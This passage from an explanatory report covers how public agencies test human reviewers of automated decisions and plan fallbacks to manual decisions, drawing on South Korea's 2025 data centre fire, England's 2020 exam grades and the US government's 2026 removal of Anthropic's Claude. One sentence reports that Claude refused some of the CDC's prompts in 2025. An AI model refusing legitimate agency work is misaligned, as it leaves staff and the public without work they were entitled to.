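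The interviews were more informative. Participants liked the efficiency but wanted a person to have more than a symbolic role. They also wanted to talk to someone before the decision, so that their circumstances would be understood, and again afterwards, for help with an appeal. Review and deferral don't guarantee these conversations, because an official can do both without speaking to the applicant.

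### Testing the reviewers

An agency that tests its reviewers by planting known errors among real files measures only *c*. To measure *w*, it also has to plant files whose output is correct. A reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test with only wrong outputs.

The test needs many more correct outputs than wrong ones, because *w* is usually small. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and wrongly change 10 of 1,000 correct outputs. The true value of *c* is then probably between 50 and 69 percent, and that of *w* between 0.5 and 1.8 percent. Review would do more harm than good if the system's error rate fell below a threshold somewhere between 0.7 and 3.5 percent. That range is wide, but an office whose system errs on 8 percent of cases could still conclude that its reviewers are worth keeping.

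The planted errors should resemble ones the system could really make, such as the missing family history in Allegheny County. They should also be rare, because reviewers who see one in every few files will be more alert than usual, and the test will overstate how well they normally perform. The agency has to withdraw the test files before any decision on them takes effect. It would be fairer to tell staff that test cases exist, though not which files they are.

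Real overrides need checking too, and counting them is not enough. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, writes about supervising AI agents in software development and proposes recording, with every important choice, the condition that would have changed it. A benefits official might write, "I reversed this refusal because the employer confirmed that the job ended in March; had it continued, I would have refused." A colleague could check that with one telephone call. Lumbroso gives a few illustrations but no controlled evidence that such records improve decisions, and they take time to write. An office that defers a fifth of its cases to officials can find that time more easily than one whose officials review every case.

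## Planning to go back to manual decisions

Public bodies stop using automated systems for different reasons, and the reason determines what they need next. If the system is down, staff may lose the case records too, but they have no reason to doubt its earlier decisions. If it is running but turns out to be wrong or unlawful, the records are intact but its past decisions are in doubt. If the supplier withdraws the product, or the government bars the supplier, the office may have months to prepare and may be able to switch to another product instead of going back to manual work.

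Governments have recently lost or given up automated systems on a large scale. In 2020 England abandoned exam grades that a statistical formula had produced, and in 2025 a fire took hundreds of South Korean government systems offline. Neither failure involved AI, but in 2026 the US government told its agencies to stop using Claude, a language model.

### South Korea's data centre fire

On the evening of September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery exploded while workers were replacing it at the National Information Resources Service, a government data centre in Daejeon. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours. Lee (2025), in *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*, reported that the centre housed 647 government systems and the fire directly damaged 96 of them. Officials shut down all 647 to prevent further damage, according to a report on the Indian news site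 New Kerala, so about 85 percent of the systems went offline as a precaution. Shutting them down was probably sensible, but it means that a fallback plan also has to cover systems that the fault does not damage.

The government had been building a disaster recovery system with copies in more than one region, but it was not yet fully working. Early estimates of the repair time were short and changed within a day. On the morning of September 29, *As of the morning of the 29th, 47 out of 647 systems* (The Asia Business Daily) gave an estimate of two to three weeks for the 96 destroyed systems. At a briefing the same day, the government said repairs would take up to a month (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*).

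By October 12, 260 of 709 services were back, according to The Korea Times' *36.7% of online gov't services restored after data center fire* (2025). w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reported that 450 were back on October 23. That left 259 services offline after nearly four weeks, many more than the 96 systems in the early estimates. The total had also grown from 647 to 709. Officials may have changed what they were counting or started without a complete list of what they had lost.

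The government had ranked its services, and those in the top grade came back faster. When 238 of the 709 services were back, they included 30 of the 40 in the top grade, New Kerala reported. That is 75 percent of the top grade and 31 percent of everything else. Officials gave priority to services that people need in daily life, but they also restored their own document management and internal communications early, which makes sense because officials who cannot open or send documents can do little for the public.

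Manual substitutes varied widely. A photograph in South China Morning Post's *South Korea faces digital firestorm after data centre blaze* shows some document kiosks in Seoul displaying only an out-of-order notice. At the border, travellers could not enter their Korean address on the electronic arrival card. South Korea's Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025) describes how immigration officers checked and typed in the address for them until the address data returned on September 29. Officers had to fill in only one missing field, which is about as little work as a manual fallback can require.

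The disease control agency had a harder problem, because it lost its national system for reporting infectious diseases until October 28. It sorted reports by urgency and gave each group its own channel:

| Diseases | Normal deadline | Channel during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous, such as viral haemorrhagic fevers | Immediately | Telephone hotline |
| Serious, such as measles and hepatitis A | 24 hours | Short form on a commercial website |
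| Monitored at selected clinics, such as influenza | 7 days | Weekly spreadsheet upload |

The agency had concluded that telephone and fax could not handle the volume in the middle group. Within a day it had built an online form that collected only essentials such as the disease, an age range and the number of cases, but no names. When the old system returned, local health centres entered the full official reports, which were due by November 18.

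The agency could then compare the two sets of records. The temporary form captured 3,913 cases, compared with 4,098 in the restored records, or about 95 percent. For hepatitis C it captured 350, compared with 401, or 87 percent, probably because some laboratory confirmations came in later. The agency also found a correlation of 0.99 between the totals for each disease, but this is weaker evidence, because a fallback that missed half the cases of every disease would have had a correlation of exactly 1. The results were good for an improvised system, but they depended on websites and telephone lines that did not run through Daejeon.

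### England's 2020 exam grades

In the spring of 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. These included A levels, which largely decide who gets into which university. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to produce grades without exams. The minister told Ofqual to ensure that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years," as quoted by the Economics Observatory.

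Schools sent in a grade for each student, based on the teachers' judgement, and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, the formula made little use of the teachers' grades. It took the school's results from earlier years, adjusted them for how well the current students had done in previous exams, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order. If the adjusted results gave a class of 30 three A grades, the top three students got them, and the fourth got a B even if the teacher was certain of an A. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because there were too few past results to use.

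The formula did what the minister had asked, and the national totals looked normal, but a school's past results are weak evidence of whether an individual student's grade is right. Students received the calculated grades on August 13, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). About 39 percent of A-level grades were lower than teachers had proposed. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, a later study of the affected students, says that calculated grades "did not command public confidence".

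The switch took only days because teachers had submitted a grade for every student before the formula ran, and the exam boards just had to reissue results using those grades. Few agencies have a second opinion on every case, but an agency could get something similar by having staff record their own view before they see the system's output.

Students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade, as *Grading gaps in summer 2020* explains. This avoided disappointing a second group of students, but it raised results. Teachers' grades were on average about half a grade above those of earlier years, according to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020*, and two-thirds of students had at least one A-level result raised.

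Taking the higher of two marks pushes results up even when both marks are right on average. In that case, if their errors are unrelated, normally distributed and typically *s* in size, the higher mark will on average be about 0.56 × *s* too high. An agency that promises people the better of the automated and the manual decision should expect the same effect.

Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that grades rose most at schools and colleges with weaker past results, probably because students already near the top had little room to rise. The gap between male and female students at A level also narrowed. Other relationships between grades and students' characteristics changed little. Nobody can say which set of grades was more accurate, because students didn't sit the exams.

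Going back to manual decisions can therefore change the standard as well as the method. Managers should know the size of that change before it becomes public. An office can estimate it in advance by having staff decide a few hundred cases without the system and comparing their approval rate with the system's. If staff approve 84 percent of claims and the system approves 78 percent, then 1,500 manual decisions will include about 90 more approvals than the system would have given.

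### The US government and Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied its AI model, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The company's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the defence department wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. On February 27, 2026, with the dispute unresolved, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as defence six months to phase it out.

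The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records what followed. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude that same day. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on March 2 it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". That was the right instruction, but it came after the announcement. The nuclear security agency told teams to pause work it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's models, rather than switch to a fallback.

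This was a fairly mild test for civilian agencies. FedScoop lists uses such as drafting analytical reports, helping with code and summarising documents, which staff can generally still do without the tool, though more slowly. An office that had let a model decide claims would have had much more difficulty.

The defence department took longer to switch. A memo of March 5 gave its components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that relying solely on one model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute. The contractor Lockheed Martin expected little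 disruption because it did not depend on a single supplier of language models, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

The courts have disagreed about the government's measures. The California court blocked them on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, though agencies could still lawfully choose other suppliers. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a different statute. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An agency could not have planned around the eventual ruling, because access ended within hours and the litigation has lasted most of a year.

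Fallback plans should also reflect how an agency receives the software. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the defence department's systems, so the department controlled whether the model stayed on. In 2025, by contrast, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. The company and its partners then worked with the agency to fix this. Such refusals amount to a partial withdrawal of the tool, so staff need to know who handles the cases it refuses.

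Contracts can require notice before a model is replaced and let the agency keep running its current version in the meantime. A new model will make different mistakes and may give high confidence scores to different cases, so the old rule for passing cases to staff may not suit it. The agency should also keep a set of its own past cases with carefully checked answers, so that it can test this in days.

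### Who may order the switch

A fallback plan should name the person who can order the switch to manual decisions and the condition for doing it. For an outage, a fixed time limit works better than a repair estimate. For example, if the system has been down for two hours, staff start deciding the most urgent cases by hand, regardless of when engineers expect to fix it. Starting early wastes a few hours of work if the system comes back, but the Korean estimates show the risk of waiting for a promised repair.

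It is harder to decide when a running system is bad enough to stop. Suppose a system normally errs on 4 percent of cases, and staff thoroughly re-examine 200 random cases a week. They should find about 8 errors. Chance alone would produce 16 or more in fewer than one week in 100, so 16 would be a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If the true error rate doubled to 8 percent, the alarm would go off in slightly more than half of weeks, and the office would usually notice within two or three weeks. With a lower threshold, the office would notice sooner but get more false alarms.

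Random sampling can miss a fault that affects a small group severely, so the office also needs to watch complaints and successful appeals. A low error rate doesn't justify running an unlawful system, so credible legal advice that a calculation has no legal basis should be enough to pause it until the legal question is settled.

The person with the power to pause a system should not be responsible for its savings. Robodebt's managers had received advice and complaints and had the authority to stop the scheme, but they continued it. An agency could let its chief legal officer or head of audit order a pause, and require the minister to publish reasons for lifting it. A pause can cover only some decisions. Australia's employment department stopped only automated cancellations, and an office could likewise let a system keep approving applications but send its refusals to staff.

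If a supplier is leaving, the agency should start its plan when the dispute or notice period begins. Before access ends, staff should have a list of every task that uses the product, including tasks that use it through other companies' software.

### What to decide first, and what to let run

People can rarely handle as many cases as the automated system, so they need an order of priority. It is better to rank cases first by the harm a delay would do and whether anyone could undo it later than by when they arrived. A family with no income comes before a family waiting for a small correction, even if the second family has waited longer.

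Some cases can go without a decision for a while. Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day: 100 from people with no other income, 300 renewals of existing payments, and 600 others. Staff can decide 150 a day by hand, so they take all 100 urgent cases and 50 of the 600 others. The office continues the existing payments until their next regular review, which keeps the renewals out of the queue. The queue then grows by 550 cases a day instead of 850.

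Over ten days, that interim rule covers 3,000 renewals. If 4 percent of those people no longer qualify, the office wrongly pays 120 people $300 each, a total of $36,000. Without the rule, the other 2,880 would go without money they are entitled to. The office also has to be technically able to make the payments, for instance by keeping a copy of the last payment file somewhere the bank can still reach.

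New applicants have no earlier payment to continue, but an office can give them a provisional one. In the Dutch benefits scandal, advance payments became ruinous debts when the tax authority later found small mistakes. A provisional payment should therefore come with a written limit on what the state may reclaim. The agency needs legal authority for such rules, which is much easier to get before an outage than during one.

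### Records, public notice and a log

Staff cannot decide a renewal if the file is in the system that has failed. At a minimum, an office needs blank forms, current payment rates, a contact list and a recent read-only copy of its case files stored elsewhere. Staff must also be able to log in to the copy when the main login service is down. Copies go out of date, within hours in the case of British air traffic control, but most benefit records change slowly enough for last night's copy to be useful.

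If the system's data are wrong, a copy will have the same errors, so staff need a different source, such as payslips or a telephone call to the employer.

The public needs to know which services are affected, how to apply in the meantime and what happens to deadlines. Agencies should automatically suspend penalties for missed deadlines, because people cannot comply through a website that is offline. When a system has made wrong decisions, the agency also has to reach people who do not know they were affected. Robodebt letters often went to old addresses, so an apology sent to the same addresses would miss many of the same people.

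Officials should log every manual decision as they make it, recording who decided, when, what documents they saw, what they could not check, and which interim rule they used. Without a log, the restored system may have no record that someone applied, or may pay them twice. The Korean disease agency avoided much of this problem by collecting its temporary reports in one central spreadsheet.

Before relying on a repaired system, the agency can also use the log to test it, by running the system on the cases staff decided during the outage and looking into each disagreement. Some will turn out to be staff errors and others software errors, and the agency can correct both. This is an unusually good test because staff decided those cases without any output from the system to sway them.

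### Working off the backlog

When the system comes back, the disruption is far from over. Take the office with 1,000 cases a day and 150 manual decisions, this time without the interim rule for renewals. After a 10-day outage, the number of cases waiting is

(1,000 − 150) × 10 = 8,500.

If the restored system can clear 1,300 cases a day, 1,000 of those go on new arrivals and only 300 on the backlog. Recovery takes 8,500 / 300, or about 28 days. In general, with *a* arrivals a day, *m* manual decisions a day, an outage of *T* days and a restored capacity of *c*, the recovery time is

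(*a* − *m*) × *T* / (*c* − *a*).

The spare capacity, *c* − *a*, has a very large effect:

| Change | Cases waiting when the system returns | Days to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,500 | 28 |
| Staff decide 300 a day by hand | 7,000 | 23 |
| Existing payments continue (300 a day) | 5,500 | 18 |
| Outage lasts 5 days | 4,250 | 14 |
| Restored system clears 1,500 a day | 8,500 | 17 |
| Restored system clears 1,100 a day | 8,500 | 85 |

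Cases spend a total of about 163,000 case-days in the queue, nearly three-quarters of them after the system is working again. If cases are handled first come, first served, someone who applies on the day of the repair still waits about six and a half days, so it is a mistake for an agency to send its extra staff home that day.

Staff capacity, rather than the software, may limit the recovery. Suppose that the system normally passes one case in five to staff, who can handle 200 a day. To clear 1,300 cases a day, they would have to handle 260. If they can't, the backlog of about 1,700 difficult cases will never clear, because the 200 new ones that arrive each day will take up all their time. The dashboard might show a rapid recovery while people with difficult cases keep waiting.

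When a system is found to be wrong, the agency has a much larger backlog of old decisions to re-examine. A system that decided 1,000 cases a day for 250 working days has made 250,000 decisions, and staff reviewing 150 a day would need more than six years to check them all. If the fault affected only cases with a particular feature, and these were 5 percent of the total, staff would have 12,500 to review, which would take 83 working days. The agency can pick out those cases only if it recorded which version of the rules or model decided each one, and on what data. Otherwise it may have to cancel decisions in bulk, as Australia did.

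### Whether staff forget how

All of this assumes that officials can still decide a case unaided. The best-known evidence that AI can erode such an ability comes from Polish hospitals. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 highly experienced doctors at four centres that began using AI to spot growths in the bowel in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

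The study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. The total number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. They found adenomas in 25.3 percent of the examinations they did with AI, also below the earlier 28.4 percent. Since AI usually helps doctors find more, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that conditions were worse for everyone. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have become less watchful when the AI was off, and the study cannot show whether a few weeks of practice would fix that.

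Older research suggests which skills are most at risk. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even where they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 results in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* and similarly found that people lost cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones. Assessing a benefit claim requires both thinking and accuracy, so government staff who stop doing it may lose the skill relatively quickly.

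None of these studies took place in such an office, though, and officials have more time to look up a rule than pilots or doctors do. Some people argue that losing a skill is harmless if a tool has reliably replaced it, as calculators have replaced long division. That is reasonable for adding up income, but it is a poor argument for losing the judgement that staff are supposed to use every day to check the system.

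A refresher course can probably restore a forgotten skill, but officials who joined after automation never learned to make the decisions manually. A contingency plan that counts them as trained staff will overstate how many decisions the agency can make without the system.

### Drills and rotation

A drill is a planned period in which staff work without the system. In the cheapest kind, managers talk through an outage around a table and check who can order the switch to manual decisions, whether that person has a deputy, and whether the telephone numbers work. This finds gaps in the plan but doesn't measure how fast staff can decide claims.

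To test the plan for manual decisions, a team has to decide cases with the system switched off. It can begin with copies of old files, so that mistakes harm nobody, and move on to live cases once the error rate is acceptable. The drill should also cut off the shared database and the usual login, since otherwise it will miss dependencies that cause trouble in a real failure. The agency should measure how long staff take to start, how many cases they decide an hour and how many they get wrong. If ten people decide 40 cases in a morning when the plan was based on 75, the agency can correct the plan before the system fails.

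Officials might keep their skills if they regularly take turns deciding claims manually, but an occasional drill will not be enough. Suppose 30 officials each spend half a day a fortnight deciding five claims without the system's output. That takes 5 percent of their time and covers 150 of the 10,000 claims that arrive in those ten working days. If the agency picks the claims at random and compares the officials' decisions with the system's, it also gets a regular check on the software. An expert can settle the disagreements and tell the official and the technical team what went wrong.

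If the system is more accurate than the officials, rotation will give some of those 150 applicants a worse decision than the system would have. The agency can avoid most of this harm by having the official decide first and then showing them the system's output before the decision takes effect.

### Would a second program be better than spare staff?

Spare manual capacity is expensive. Suppose the office in the backlog example hired 15 more officials, at $80,000 a year each, solely to raise its manual capacity from 150 to 300 cases a day. If it had one 10-day outage every five years, the extra staff would cost $6 million per outage. They would save about 46,000 case-days of waiting, at about $130 per case-day. Many benefits pay less than that per day, so on these figures the extra capacity is too expensive. Britain's air traffic service rejected a similar idea.

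The cost objection to keeping fallback staff is much weaker when those staff have other work. Appeals officers, trainers and the officials who handle deferred cases already know the rules, and an agency can move them to manual decisions for two weeks. The agency still has to pay for the rotation and drills, and their normal work is delayed, but it doesn't have to pay 15 people to wait for the automated system to fail.

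A simpler program is often a better first backup than manual decisions. Many renewals involve no change of circumstances, and a short list of fixed rules can approve them. If such a program decided 500 cases a day during the outage and people decided 150, the backlog after 10 days would be 3,500 instead of 8,500, and clearing it would take 12 days instead of 28. Unlike people, the program doesn't get bored or forget. But it has to run on separate equipment with its own copy of the data, and someone has to update it whenever the law changes, because applying outdated rules unnoticed could be worse than a delay.

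A second language model from another company is the obvious backup if a supplier leaves, and it may be all an agency needs for drafting and summarising. It won't help if both models run in a data centre that burns down. It also can't be relied on when the agency's own instructions are wrong. Any program that divided annual income by 26 would have raised the same false debts as Robodebt, and a second formula with the same instruction to preserve past results would probably have angered England's students just as much.

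People are most useful where the software's specification is in doubt or a case does not fit the rules. A simple backup program would leave those same cases undecided. In the example, it leaves 500 a day and staff can handle 150, so the agency still has to decide which of the other 350 can safely wait.
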